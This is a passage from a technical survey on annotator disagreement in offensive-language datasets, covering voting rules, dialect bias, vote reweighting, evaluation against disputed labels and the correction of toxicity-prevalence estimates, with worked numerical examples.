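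Written rules can also determine which answers are right. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes prescriptive annotation, in which people apply a given policy whatever they think of it, from descriptive annotation, in which they report their own opinions. Which votes count as errors depends on the approach. Suppose a policy bans all slurs, including reclaimed ones, and an annotator accepts a friendly tweet that contains one. This vote is an error under prescriptive annotation, but under descriptive annotation it is an error only if the annotator misread the tweet or clicked the wrong box.

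To compare the approaches, the researchers gave 200 tweets from the Davidson data to three groups of 20 crowd workers in the UK. The original annotators had split two to one on every tweet, with the majority voting hateful on half of them and non-hateful on the rest.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether you personally find the post hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
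| Apply a short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Apply detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Detailed guidelines removed most of the disagreement, even on tweets chosen because people had disagreed about them. The short definition did not help. Workers who saw it disagreed about much the same tweets as workers who gave personal opinions, probably because they fell back on their own views.

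The experiment also casts doubt on the original labels. The published figures imply that, under the detailed guidelines, about 83% of all votes went to one answer and 17% to the other, so a majority of the 20 workers could have chosen the less common answer for at most about a third of the tweets. Since the original labels were evenly split, at least 15% of them would have changed, although some of the changes may be due to the different definition of hate speech.

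Many datasets fall between the two approaches. Röttger and colleagues judged OLID and the Founta data moderately prescriptive but could not clearly place the Davidson data in either category. The Davidson annotators received a brief definition that left room for personal judgment, so a dissenting annotator might have misapplied the definition or held a different opinion.

With a prescriptive policy, a majority vote is a reasonable way to remove annotators' mistakes, and repeated disagreement can reveal gaps in the guidelines. But high agreement shows only that annotators applied the policy consistently, and someone still has to decide whose view of offence it should express. With descriptive annotation, a majority label discards the differences of opinion that the project set out to record. Yet a platform still has to remove a post or leave it up, and it cannot determine from a survey of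 opinion alone how many objections should be enough for removal.

### Annotators who are usually right

People can be right about most posts and still be wrong about a particular kind. Tweets in African American English, a group of dialects common among Black Americans, may be an example. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) used a program to estimate, from each tweet's words, the probability that it was in African American English. That probability correlated at 0.42 with the "offensive" label in the Davidson data and at 0.35 with the "abusive" label in the Founta data.

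Classifiers learned this association. Among tweets that the crowd had put in other classes, one trained on the Davidson data labelled 46.3% of those in African American English as offensive, and 9.0% of those in white-aligned English. For a classifier trained on the Founta data, the corresponding rates for "abusive" were 26.0% and 4.5%. These errors are measured against the crowd's own labels, so they show that the classifiers exaggerated a pattern in the votes, not that the votes were wrong.

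Davidson's team collected tweets by searching for words from a list of hate terms, some of which have friendly uses in African American English, and this may explain part of the correlation. The researchers therefore also ran the classifiers on 56 million other tweets. The Davidson-trained classifier gave tweets in African American English an average probability of 38.7% of being offensive, compared with 18.5% for white-aligned English. Calling this gap bias assumes, as the researchers state, that neither dialect's tweets are more toxic on average. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) reports a similar pattern with classifiers trained on five Twitter datasets.

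Annotators' beliefs also affect their votes. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 Americans to rate 15 posts, five of which expressed prejudice against Black people, and then to answer questions about their own attitudes. Those who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs rated the prejudiced posts as less offensive (correlation of −0.51) and less racist (−0.57). In a second experiment, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six ratings per post. More conservative annotators found tweets in African American English more offensive and more racist, although the first experiment had shown no significant link between politics and how offensive people found such tweets.

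A defender of the majority can point out that two groups with different average ratings can still produce the same majority label. Black annotators rated the five prejudiced posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness on average, and white annotators rated them 3.59. A majority of each group might well have labelled these posts offensive. Annotators' beliefs matter more for posts near the cut-off, where a small shift in opinion changes the result.

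### Independent mistakes

Annotators usually work alone, but that doesn't guarantee that their mistakes are independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that votes can be correlated because they have a common cause, such as misleading evidence that every juror saw. Annotators who see a tweet without its author or conversation all lack the same information, so many of them may misread it in the same way.

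In 2019, Sap and colleagues tested what happens when annotators get some of this information. Five people judged each of 1,351 tweets under each set of instructions, with different people for each set. The table gives the share of "yes" answers for tweets in African American English.

| Annotators were told to consider | Offensive to you? | Could be offensive to anyone? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 26.9% | 42.5% |
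| The tweet's dialect | 23.2% | 33.1% |
| The author's likely race | 18.0% | 30.1% |

Both prompts significantly reduced the share of tweets that annotators thought could offend anyone, but only the prompt about race significantly reduced the share that offended the annotators themselves. If annotators answered more accurately with the added information, some of their original objections were shared mistakes. But about 75% of the annotators were white, and the researchers note that annotators may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced.

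Majority voting corrects fewer errors when annotators tend to misread the same posts. Suppose annotators are right 80% of the time on four fifths of posts, but only 30% of the time on the remaining fifth, which are easy to misread. Each annotator is right 70% of the time overall. A majority of three is right on 0.8 × 0.896 + 0.2 × 0.216 = 76% of posts, slightly below the 78.4% expected if mistakes were independent. With more annotators, the majority's accuracy levels off at about 80% instead of approaching 100%, because extra votes make the wrong label more likely to win on the confusing posts.

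Shared mistakes limit the benefit of a majority vote but don't necessarily remove it. In this example, three annotators still do better than one. If every annotator misreads a tweet, both a majority rule and a unanimity rule give it the wrong label. The dialect experiment suggests that better information can correct some such mistakes.

### Who gets to vote

If the right label depends on people's opinions, the argument must also assume that the annotators represent the people whose judgment should count. Condorcet did not need this assumption, because anyone who is good at establishing the facts can help answer a factual question.

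The workers who labelled the Founta data were far from representative of any obvious population. Founta and colleagues asked them for basic personal details. Two thirds were men, 57.7% reported an annual income below €10,000, and 48% came from Venezuela. Only 9.8% came from the United States, although all the tweets were in English. If every worker judged the same number of tweets and workers were assigned at random, Venezuelans were a majority of the five annotators on about 46% of tweets, and about 60% of tweets had no American annotator.

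These figures do not show that the labels are wrong. English-language Twitter had users in many countries, and a Venezuelan who reads English well may apply a written definition as accurately as an American. Bhandari argues that annotators need not share the background of a post's targets if a precise codebook tells them how to label the post. But the definitions in this project overlapped and left much to personal judgment, so the workers' backgrounds matter more.

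In *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021) measured how well majority labels match the views of individual annotators. They calculated Cohen's kappa between each person's labels and the majority label on the same texts. In a dataset about emotions, kappa for the label "disgust" was below 0.3 for 27 of 82 annotators. In a dataset about positive and negative sentiment, it was similarly low for more than 450 of 1,481 annotators. Some of these people may have been careless, and kappa tends to be low for rare labels.

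The sentiment data also includes annotators' race. White annotators had an average kappa of 0.42 with the majority label, and Black annotators had 0.37. The researchers report that this difference was statistically significant, but the standard deviation within each group was about 0.26, roughly five times the difference. Their test also seems to have used 2,390 data points, more than the number of annotators, so the evidence may be weaker than it looks. They found no significant differences by gender or politics. These results are all for sentiment labels, but the same method could be applied to offensive speech.

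In *Characterising and Mitigating Aggregation-Bias in Crowdsourced Toxicity Annotations*, Balayn, Mavridis and colleagues (2018) found that only 0.09% of 4,301 annotators of Wikipedia comments, or about four people, always agreed with the majority about toxicity. An annotator who disagrees once in 500 comments fails this test. Agreement with the majority fell after the researchers removed the 50 least reliable workers. Most of these workers gave the same non-toxic answer every time, which usually matched the majority because most comments were harmless. Agreeing with the majority is therefore poor evidence that an annotator is careful.

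### Targeted groups in the minority

The people a post attacks may be a small part of the annotator pool. Suppose 10% of annotators belong to the targeted group, and a post offends 90% of them but only 20% of everyone else. Then 27% of all annotators would label it offensive. A majority of five randomly chosen annotators would label it offensive only 13% of the time, compared with 99% if all five came from the targeted group.

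In *When the Majority is Wrong*, Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) argue that members of the targeted group are usually well placed to judge such posts, because they bear the harm and know more about it. The researchers built a system that predicts which group a comment targets, and then how annotators from that group would rate it from 0 to 4. They used the same comments as the jury-learning study. Predictions based on the text alone missed the targeted group's average rating by 0.76 points. Adding annotators' personal details and their answers about online experiences reduced the error to 0.59.

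The system could flag comments on which the targeted group probably disagrees with the majority, for a moderator to review. But the experiment measures how well the system predicts ratings, not how often majority labels contradict the targeted group's view. In a check of 100 comments, the system identified the targeted group or groups exactly right in only 58.

Fleisig and colleagues also warn against treating a group as having one opinion, and against using predictions as a substitute for recruiting its members. *Annotators with Attitudes* supports this caution, since it found no significant difference between Black and white annotators in how offensive they considered tweets in African American English. Hiring more Black annotators might therefore change the labels of such tweets less than giving all annotators information about the dialect. *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic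 Offensiveness Modeling* (2026) prompts a language model to predict the rating of an annotator with given characteristics, and to predict no adjustment if that person's group reads the post about the same way as everyone else.

### Reweighting votes to match a population

A builder who has already collected votes can give more weight to underrepresented annotators. Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, borrow a method from survey research. They give each annotator in group s the weight

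w = Pₛ / Sₛ,

where Pₛ is the group's share of the population and Sₛ its share of the annotators. Suppose groups A and B each make up half the population, but A supplies six of a post's nine annotators and B only three. The weights are 0.5 / 0.667 = 0.75 for A and 0.5 / 0.333 = 1.5 for B. A vote from B therefore counts twice as much as a vote from A, which the method achieves by adding a copy of every B vote to the training data.

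This can reverse a majority. If one of the six A annotators and all three B annotators flag a post, it has four votes out of nine and counts as not offensive. After the copying, it has seven out of 12 and counts as offensive.

The researchers tested the method in a simulation based on 3,000 tweets from the experiment on question layout. They created two types of artificial annotator, whose chance of flagging each tweet was five to 30 percentage points below or above the share of real annotators who had flagged it. They then trained RoBERTa on balanced votes, on votes with too few of the stricter annotators, and on votes corrected by copying.

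For offensive language, training on the unbalanced votes moved the classifier's scores further from the real vote shares, and the error grew as the two types differed more. Copying removed nearly all of this extra error. F1 hardly differed between the training sets, so a developer who checked only F1 would have missed the problem. For hate speech, which received only 16.7% of votes, copying brought no clear improvement on the full set of tweets, but it did help on tweets that 40% to 60% of the real annotators had flagged.

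The simulation favours the method because annotator type was the only systematic cause of disagreement and the researchers knew every annotator's type. People building real datasets have to guess which characteristics matter. If politics affects ratings of tweets in African American English more than race does, as *Annotators with Attitudes* suggests, weighting by race would do little for those tweets. A characteristic may also matter only for some posts. *Who and What?* (2026) found that the presence of hateful words affected older annotators' choices more than younger annotators' choices.

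Copying votes adds no new opinions either. If a group makes up 10% of the population but 2% of the annotators, each annotator from that group gets a weight of 5, so their mistakes also count five times. Recruiting a representative pool avoids such large weights, but can still leave few people from each minority. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) describes POPQUORN, a dataset of 1,500 comments rated for offensiveness by a pool of 262 annotators designed to resemble the US population. Of these annotators, 65 were not white.

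Matching the population also leaves small groups outvoted. In the earlier example, the targeted group made up 10% of the pool, so if it is also 10% of the population, reweighting changes nothing. *ModelCitizens* (2025) instead recruited 828 people and collected six ratings per post, half of them from the group the post was about. This gives the group far more influence than its share of the population would. Whether it should have that influence is a moral question, and the answer may depend on whether the classifier is meant to measure public opinion or protect people from attacks.

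### When one objection is enough

If the majority can overlook an attack on a minority, a builder might label a post offensive whenever at least one annotator objects. This prevents the others from outvoting an annotator who is the only member of the targeted group, but it also lets any other annotator's lone objection decide the label.

Speakers of stigmatised dialects could suffer most from this. In the 2019 experiment, annotators given no extra information said that 26.9% of the tweets in African American English offended them personally. If these objections were spread evenly, about 79% of the tweets would get at least one objection from five annotators. The real figure would be lower, because objections tend to fall on the same tweets, but it could not be below 26.9%. Telling annotators to consider the author's likely race would reduce the 79% figure only to 63%.

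Some objections may reflect prejudice. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, more conservative annotators gave significantly higher racism ratings to tweets in African American English that contained a reclaimed slur. If one vote were enough, a single annotator who sees ordinary friendly speech as racist could put it in the offensive class, even if four people who know the dialect disagreed. An unusually strict annotator could also do this without meaning harm, and a malicious one could do it to any post by a group they dislike.

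Defenders of the one-vote rule can answer that some mistakes are worse than others. If overlooking an offensive post does c times as much harm as wrongly flagging a harmless one, flagging a post does less expected harm whenever the probability that it is offensive exceeds

1 / (1 + c).

When both mistakes are equally bad, this cut-off is one half, as in a majority vote. When overlooking an offensive post is three times as bad as labelling a harmless one offensive, the cut-off falls to one quarter. If the vote share is a good estimate of the probability, one vote out of three is then enough, but one vote out of ten is enough only when overlooking an offensive post is more than nine times as bad. Such a ratio is easier to defend for alerting moderators, the use Leite and colleagues had in mind, than for automatic deletion.

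## Testing a classifier when the right answer is disputed

The same voting rule usually produces the labels for both training and testing, because builders turn the votes into labels before setting some posts aside as a test set. A high test score therefore shows that the classifier can reproduce the rule's results on new posts, but not that people who read those posts would agree with the classifier.

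### One set of predictions, three scores

Suppose three annotators judge each of 1,000 posts, and their votes split about as they did in ToLD-Br. Of these posts, 560 get no "offensive" votes, 230 get one, 140 get two and 70 get three. A classifier flags 28, 69, 98 and 63 posts from these groups, 258 in total.

| Votes needed | Offensive posts | Of these, flagged | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
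| 1 | 440 | 230 | 0.89 | 0.52 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 210 | 161 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 70 | 63 | 0.24 | 0.90 | 0.38 |

The classifier makes the same predictions in every row. A stricter rule cannot raise precision, because it removes the offensive label from some flagged posts and adds it to none. Recall rises in this example because the classifier catches a larger share of the posts that everyone objects to.

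Suppose three other classifiers each learn one of the rules perfectly, so each has a precision and recall of 1 on its own test labels. The next table compares their decisions with the 3,000 individual votes, of which 720 are for "offensive".

| Rule learned | Posts flagged | Share of votes on flagged posts that are for "offensive" | Share of all "offensive" votes that fall on flagged posts |
|---|---|---|---|
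| One vote | 440 | 55% | 100% |
| Majority | 210 | 78% | 68% |
| Unanimity | 70 | 100% | 29% |

Annotators reject nearly half of the flags from the "perfect" one-vote classifier, while the "perfect" unanimity classifier misses most of their objections.

Tie-breaking also affects test labels. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) uses a reference set of 3,000 comments with only 7,082 votes on whether they are hate speech. The votes tied on 379 comments, and the researchers set a label for each before their experiments. Breaking these ties differently could change a classifier's measured accuracy by up to 12.6 percentage points.

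The circularity is more direct when language models help write the answer key. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compares ways of using language models as judges and acknowledges that some of the correct answers for one task came from the judges' own consensus. A judge can gain points on such a test by making the same mistakes as the others.

### The disagreement deconvolution

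Scoring a classifier against individual votes avoids having to choose a voting rule, but some of those votes are slips. In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) tried to remove the slips before scoring. They wanted to compare the classifier with each annotator's primary label, the answer that person would give most often if they judged the same post many times, attentively and without remembering their earlier answers.

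The method starts by estimating how often people depart from their primary label. If this happens with probability f, two independent answers from the same person differ with probability r = 2f(1 − f), so

f = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2.

Jigsaw's dataset of 1.8 million comments contains 100,696 repeated judgments. Few comments had more than two, so the researchers pooled comments with similar vote shares. On comments that 55% to 60% of annotators had called toxic, people contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, which gives f = 0.176.

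The next step adjusts the vote share v of each label:

v* = (v − f) / (1 − 2f), or zero if v is smaller than f.

If six of ten people call a comment toxic, the adjusted share is (0.6 − 0.176) / (1 − 0.352) = 0.65, which leaves 0.35 for "not toxic". The adjustment raises the majority's share because slips make opinion look more evenly divided than it is. When a minority's share is smaller than f (0.176 here), the method treats all its votes as slips.

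The researchers then draw ten labels for each comment from the adjusted shares and discard a fraction f of them. Comments on which people often contradict themselves keep fewer labels, so they count for less. The researchers then compare the classifier's single prediction for each comment with each remaining label. If the classifier flags the comment in the example, about 65% of the labels agree with it and 35% disagree.

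For datasets without repeated judgments, the researchers predict each annotator's votes from those of similar annotators and use the error rate as f.

They applied the method to a popular type of classifier from a Jigsaw competition and to an imaginary one that always predicts the majority label.

| Classifier | Test labels | AUC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | Majority | 0.973 | 0.527 | 0.827 |
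| Real | Adjusted individual | 0.726 | 0.514 | 0.499 |
| Perfect majority predictor | Adjusted individual | 0.734 | 0.774 | 0.494 |
| Perfect majority predictor | Raw individual | 0.697 | 0.710 | 0.413 |

The real classifier's precision barely changed, but its recall fell sharply. Many individual objections concern comments that most people accept, so even a perfect majority predictor misses about half of all objections. Disagreement matters much less in some other tasks. A perfect majority predictor matched 99.7% of the adjusted labels in a task about word meanings and 91.1% in one about recognising objects in pictures.

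Gordon and colleagues describe the perfect predictor's scores as the highest that any classifier could achieve. For AUC, this is true only of classifiers that answer yes or no. A classifier with graded scores can do better by ranking a comment that 40% of people find toxic above one that nobody does. In the example of 1,000 posts, perfect majority predictions have an AUC of 0.81 against the individual votes, while scores equal to the vote shares reach 0.94. A classifier can also exceed the perfect predictor's recall by flagging more comments.

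A model's score drops less when it is tested against individual ratings instead of the majority vote if it predicts a separate answer for each person. *Venire* (2024) reports an AUC of 0.88 for such a model on individual toxicity ratings and 0.92 on the majority vote of five people. But a platform that makes one decision per comment cannot give each reader a different answer.

The deconvolution assumes that one value of f fits all comments with similar vote shares, and that people judge a repeated comment afresh. If they remember their earlier answer and repeat it, the deconvolution underestimates how often people slip and leaves too many slips in the test labels. It also leaves in consistent mistakes. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* gives the example of an annotator who considers sarcasm offensive but regularly fails to notice it. This annotator gives the same answer each time, so the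 deconvolution treats the mistake as an opinion.

The perfect predictor's recall also depended on how the researchers estimated f, rising from 0.494 with repeated judgments to 0.623 with similar annotators. They warn that badly chosen settings can inflate the scores, and advise competition organisers to decide on the settings in advance.

The deconvolution was tested on 577 comments that some annotators had judged at least three times, with each person's most frequent answer taken as their primary label. Compared with using single raw votes, it brought measured accuracy 27% closer to accuracy on these primary labels, and AUC 36% closer. This is an improvement, but most of the error remained.

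### Comparing a classifier with groups of people

A classifier's score is easier to interpret if people take the same test. Wulczyn and colleagues collected 20 votes on each of 8,000 Wikipedia comments, half from their random sample and half from their sample of blocked users. For each comment, they used ten randomly chosen votes as the correct answer and between one and ten of the others as a prediction. They repeated this 25 times and averaged the results.

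For AUC, the correct answer was the majority label of the ten votes, and for rank correlation it was the vote share. Both measures are multiplied by 100 here.

| Prediction from | AUC | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 worker | 88.54 | 53.58 |
| 3 workers | 95.49 | 64.75 |
| 5 workers | 97.13 | 68.27 |
| 10 workers | 98.53 | 71.11 |
| Classifier | 97.19 | 66.02 |

The classifier beat three workers on both AUC and rank correlation. Its AUC was also slightly higher than that of five workers, but the difference was well within the margin of error, and its rank correlation was lower. The researchers therefore describe it as being as good as three crowd workers. For predicting how ten workers would rank a large set of comments, the classifier is about as useful as three more workers.

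The classifier may still make different mistakes than three people would. It might miss most politely worded attacks, which three people would catch, and make up for this by doing better on other comments. A high AUC also doesn't guarantee good decisions at a particular cut-off. More than a third of the flags were wrong at the cut-off the researchers chose for counting attacks.

AUC also gives the classifier an advantage over small groups of workers. One worker's vote produces only two possible scores, and three votes produce four, so many pairs of comments tie, and each tie counts as half right. The classifier's scores are finely graded and seldom tie.

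The baseline is also partly circular, because the same pool of 4,053 workers supplied both the predictions and the answers used to score them. Wulczyn and colleagues knew little about these workers and acknowledge that Wikipedia's own community may judge personal attacks differently. If crowd workers mistake a running joke between editors for an attack, both a classifier that learns this mistake and other workers who make it score well.

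### Testing against vote shares

Instead of choosing one right answer, a researcher can give partial credit. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, does this for 1,200 test items with three to six annotators each. If k of an item's N annotators chose the positive label, the item gets the value

q = (k + 1) / (N + 2).

Flagging the item adds q to the count of true positives and 1 − q to the count of false positives. Leaving it unflagged adds q to the false negatives and 1 − q to the true negatives. With two positive votes out of three, q is 0.6, so a flag counts as 0.6 of a true positive and 0.4 of a false positive.

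With the added numbers in the formula, a few matching votes do not count as certainty. Three votes out of three give 0.8, and six out of six give 0.875. A classifier therefore cannot reach a precision of 1, even if it flags only unanimous items, and its score is not comparable with ordinary precision.

Testing against vote shares can change which classifier looks best. In *Disagreeing Rationales*, Muscato and colleagues tested several classifiers on HateXplain. The one with the highest average F1 on majority labels scored 0.699 on those labels and 0.611 against vote shares. Another classifier, trained on vote shares, scored 0.678 on majority labels and 0.697 against vote shares. The researchers used one fixed random seed, so the small difference on majority labels may be due to chance. The two classifiers also used different training methods. The researchers warn that measures based on vote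 shares are unstable when each post has few votes, and HateXplain has three per post.

A test against vote shares can also favour a classifier trained to match them. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) notes that one of its measures is the same quantity its soft-label model was trained to minimise. The researchers don't consider this circular, because the test items are new, but they rely mainly on measures that none of their models were trained on, such as whether a model is less certain about items that people disagree about more.

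For the 2025 Learning With Disagreements competition, Leonardelli and colleagues chose the Manhattan distance for yes-or-no labels. It adds up the differences between the predicted and actual shares of each answer. If 70% of annotators say yes and a model predicts 60%, the yes and no shares are each off by 0.1, so the distance is 0.2. Unlike cross-entropy, the Manhattan distance is always zero for a perfect prediction.

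Sometimes even the vote share combines answers to different questions. The annotators of *ToxiREX* answered a series of questions about what a comment implies, and two people could have different implications in mind. The researchers therefore compared predictions with each person's annotations. *Rethinking Ground Truth* (2026) keeps the vote shares but reports results separately for agreed and disputed items, so that good results on agreed items cannot hide failures on disputed ones.

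### Accepting more than one answer

A more lenient test accepts any answer that at least one annotator gave. *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024), which classifies the reasons language models give for refusing requests, reports this measure alongside agreement with the majority. In the example of 1,000 posts, either answer would count as correct on the 370 disputed posts, so the test would not measure how well a classifier handles them. The first classifier's accuracy would rise from 85.4% to 96.5% for that reason alone.

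A vote also doesn't show whether the annotator would have accepted the other answer. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) proposes asking annotators to select every answer they consider reasonable. The selected answers are called a response set.

Suppose 100 people judge two comments:

| Answers considered reasonable | Comment A | Comment B |
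|---|---|---|
| Only "toxic" | 40 | 10 |
| Only "not toxic" | 60 | 30 |
| Both | 0 | 60 |

If people must choose one answer and the 60 undecided people split evenly, both comments get 40 votes for "toxic". But 70 people would accept that label for comment B and only 40 for comment A. Guerdan and colleagues prove that single-choice votes cannot distinguish such cases unless the instructions tell people what to do when both answers fit. A clearly defined "maybe" option would solve the problem.

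One study tested nine language models as judges on 11 tasks, including toxicity. Choosing a judge by its agreement with single-choice votes gave results up to 31% worse than choosing by response sets. In an earlier version of the study with eight models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first on toxicity under the usual single-choice test and Mistral Small seventh, but Mistral Small ranked first with response sets. Newer models have replaced both, but the same problem can arise when comparing any judges.

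However, the researchers simulated the response sets instead of collecting them from people. They assumed different probabilities that someone who chose the negative answer would also have accepted the positive one. The experiment therefore shows how misleading single-choice votes could be, but not how misleading they usually are. A builder could measure this by collecting both single choices and response sets for a small sample. In the simulations, 100 items were enough to choose judges almost as well as with complete response sets.

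### One decision per post

The main objection to these tests is that a platform still has to either remove a comment or leave it up. Gordon and colleagues point out that a classifier can predict vote shares perfectly and still make decisions that many users reject. Muhumuza and colleagues similarly argue that a model that is uncertain and inaccurate on disputed posts is not ready for use.

This is a good reason to test decisions as well as scores, but it does not justify testing only against majority labels. A developer can first compare the scores with vote shares, then apply the platform's cut-off and count how many individual annotators agree with each decision. If 60% of people find a comment toxic, the other 40% disagree with removing it, and a test against individual annotators counts that disagreement.

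Platforms may also want different decisions from the same scores. Guerdan and colleagues argue that the user of a judge should decide how to treat unclear cases. One moderator might remove any comment that is toxic on a reasonable reading, while another might remove a comment only if most people would object. A platform also needs accurate scores if it sets a low cut-off because it considers missing offensive comments worse than wrongly flagging harmless ones. Comparing yes-or-no decisions with majority labels does not test whether a quarter of people would object to a comment scored 0.25. Lu and colleagues trained models that give both a label and a confidence score meant to match the vote share, so a developer can test each separately.

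Some platforms can also avoid an immediate automatic decision. *Venire* describes a system that helps community moderators review cases as a panel. Its model was 70% accurate at predicting whether five annotators would largely agree about a comment's toxicity, and 73% accurate when given the annotators' identities. At that accuracy, a platform relying on the model would send some clear cases to the panel and let some disputed ones through without review.

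## What changes in published measurements of toxicity

A platform has to decide what to do with each comment, but researchers often want only an overall figure, such as the share of toxic comments on a site or the change in that share over a year. A classifier that misjudges many individual comments can still estimate this figure well if its false alarms and misses cancel out. Whether they do depends on how common toxic comments are, and the voting rule behind the labels affects which classifications count as mistakes.

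### From classifier errors to a measured rate

Let p be the true prevalence in a collection, r the classifier's recall and f its false-positive rate, the share of harmless posts that it flags. The measured rate m, the share of all posts that it flags, is then

m = r × p + f × (1 − p).

The first term covers correct flags and the second covers false alarms. Wulczyn and colleagues report a recall of 0.63 and a false-positive rate of 0.0034 for their Wikipedia classifier at the cut-off of 0.425. If 1% of comments are attacks, correct flags make up 0.63 × 1% = 0.63% of all comments and false alarms make up 0.0034 × 99% = 0.34%, so the measured rate is 0.97%.

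| True prevalence | Correct flags | False alarms | Measured rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.13% | 0.34% | 0.47% | 27% |
| 1% | 0.63% | 0.34% | 0.97% | 65% |
| 5% | 3.15% | 0.32% | 3.47% | 91% |

The measured rate is almost right when the true rate is 1%, but it is more than double the true rate at 0.2% and nearly a third too low at 5%. These errors also distort comparisons between collections. The true rates in the first and last rows differ by a factor of 25, but the measured rates differ by a factor of only about 7.5.

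The close match at 1% comes from the way the team set the cut-off. They looked for the equal-error cut-off, where false alarms and misses are equally numerous in a random sample of comments. Setting m equal to p in the formula gives the one prevalence at which this happens:

p = f / (1 − r + f) = 0.0034 / 0.3734 = 0.91%.

That is almost exactly the 0.9% that crowd workers found in the random sample. The measured rate is too high in a collection with fewer attacks, because false alarms outnumber misses, and too low in one with more attacks. The team also set a cut-off on one part of their data and tried it on another, where the measured rate stayed within the margin of error of the rate based on human labels. Both parts came from the same population, so this result is weak evidence about how the cut-off would perform on other websites.

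### Correcting the rate

Rearranging the formula gives an estimate of the true prevalence:

p = (m − f) / (r − f).

The correction turns a measured rate of 3.47% back into 5%. When attacks are rare, most flags are false alarms, so a small error in the assumed false-positive rate can change the result a lot. For example, a measured rate of 0.5% is corrected to 0.26% if the false-positive rate is 0.34%, but to 0.10% if it is 0.44%. If the measured rate is below the false-positive rate, the formula gives a negative prevalence.

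The correction also assumes that recall and the false-positive rate stay the same in every group of posts. A researcher could instead assume that the percentage of flagged comments that are attacks, and the percentage of unflagged comments that are attacks, stay the same in every group. In the random sample these were 63% and about 0.34%, and they could be applied to any new group.

The choice matters for the Wikipedia team's conclusion that anonymous users made less than half of all attacks. The table applies both corrections to the flagged shares for anonymous users and for registered users, who wrote over ten times as many comments. It uses a rate of 0.53% for registered users because a rate of exactly 0.5% would give an overall rate below the published 0.8%.

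| Assumption | Anonymous users | Registered users | Attacks by anonymous users |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 3.1% | 0.5% | about 36% |
| Same recall and false-positive rate in both groups | 4.4% | 0.3% | about 58% |
| A flag means the same in both groups | 2.3% | 0.7% | about 24% |

The estimated share of attacks written by anonymous users is more than half under one assumption and about a quarter under the other. Wulczyn and colleagues compared classifier labels with human labels separately for logged-in and anonymous users, and took the results as evidence that the uncorrected rates were accurate. But a fifth of the random sample, the size of their test set, contains only about 70 attacks, so the comparison could have a large error.

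*Calibrate-Extrapolate* (Wu and Resnick, 2024) compares more general versions of these two assumptions, using the full range of classifier scores. The first, stable class-conditional densities, suits cases where the property comes before the text, as when a reviewer likes a product and then writes about it. The second, a stable calibration curve, suits cases where readers form a judgment from the words. Toxicity looks more like the second case. But even if readers always judge the same words the same way, the calibration curve can shift when the posts that receive a given score in a new collection differ in kind from those that received it before.

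The researchers used artificial data to measure how far the estimated prevalence is off when a method makes the wrong assumption. In one simulation, the true prevalence rose from 20% to 60% while the class-conditional densities stayed the same. The method that assumed a stable calibration curve estimated 53% with a strong classifier, but only 24% with a weak one. In another, the calibration curve stayed the same and the true prevalence was 33%, but the method that assumed stable class-conditional densities estimated 98% with a weak classifier. A better classifier therefore makes the estimate more reliable, because the estimate depends less on an assumption that researchers usually cannot check without new human labels.

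### One set of flags, three prevalences

Even if the assumption is correct, the corrected rate depends on the voting rule. Researchers calculate recall and the false-positive rate by comparing the classifier with human labels, and a different rule changes both. In the earlier example of 1,000 posts with three votes each, the classifier flagged 258, so the measured rate is 25.8% whatever the voting rule.

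| Votes needed | Recall | False-positive rate | Corrected prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.050 | 44% |
| 2 | 0.77 | 0.123 | 21% |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.210 | 7% |

Each correction perfectly recovers the prevalence under its own voting rule. A researcher needs the individual votes to calculate all three rates from the same labelled sample, because majority labels alone are enough to recover only the majority rate.

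The amount of toxicity measured depends on the voting rule even when the annotators are experienced and trained. Vidgen, Staton and colleagues (2020), in *Recalibrating classifiers for interpretable abusive content detection*, asked five people to judge the same 1,000 tweets sent to candidates in the 2017 British election. All five had at least six weeks' experience of labelling hateful content and two more weeks of training. The strictest called 103 tweets toxic and the most lenient 12. A rule that needs only one vote would therefore label at least 103 of the tweets toxic, while a rule that needs all five would label at most 12. The researchers sampled tweets from across the whole range of classifier scores, so neither figure estimates how common toxic tweets were.

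However, Rajadesingan, Budak and Resnick (2021), in *Political Discussion is Abundant in Non-political Subreddits (and Less Toxic)*, found that fairly low agreement between annotators did not greatly affect their estimate of how many Reddit comments were political. Disagreement changes a total less when dissenters would add about as many posts to the class as they would remove. In ToLD-Br these were not balanced, since more than half of the tweets with any toxic vote had only one.

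### What a Perspective score means

Many published measurements of toxicity come from Perspective API. Hartmann and colleagues put its peak use at 500 million requests a day. *The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021) describes the ratings from which its main score derives. At least ten crowd workers rated each comment on a four-point scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic", without seeing the conversation. Jigsaw combined each comment's ratings into a single label. It also used the ratings to train a severe toxicity model, which targets only the "very toxic" end of the scale. A researcher who switches from one score to the other therefore changes the class definition as well as the model.

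Jigsaw presents the score as the probability that a reader would find a comment toxic, not as a measure of how bad the comment is. If the scores worked this way in every collection, the average score would estimate the average vote share.

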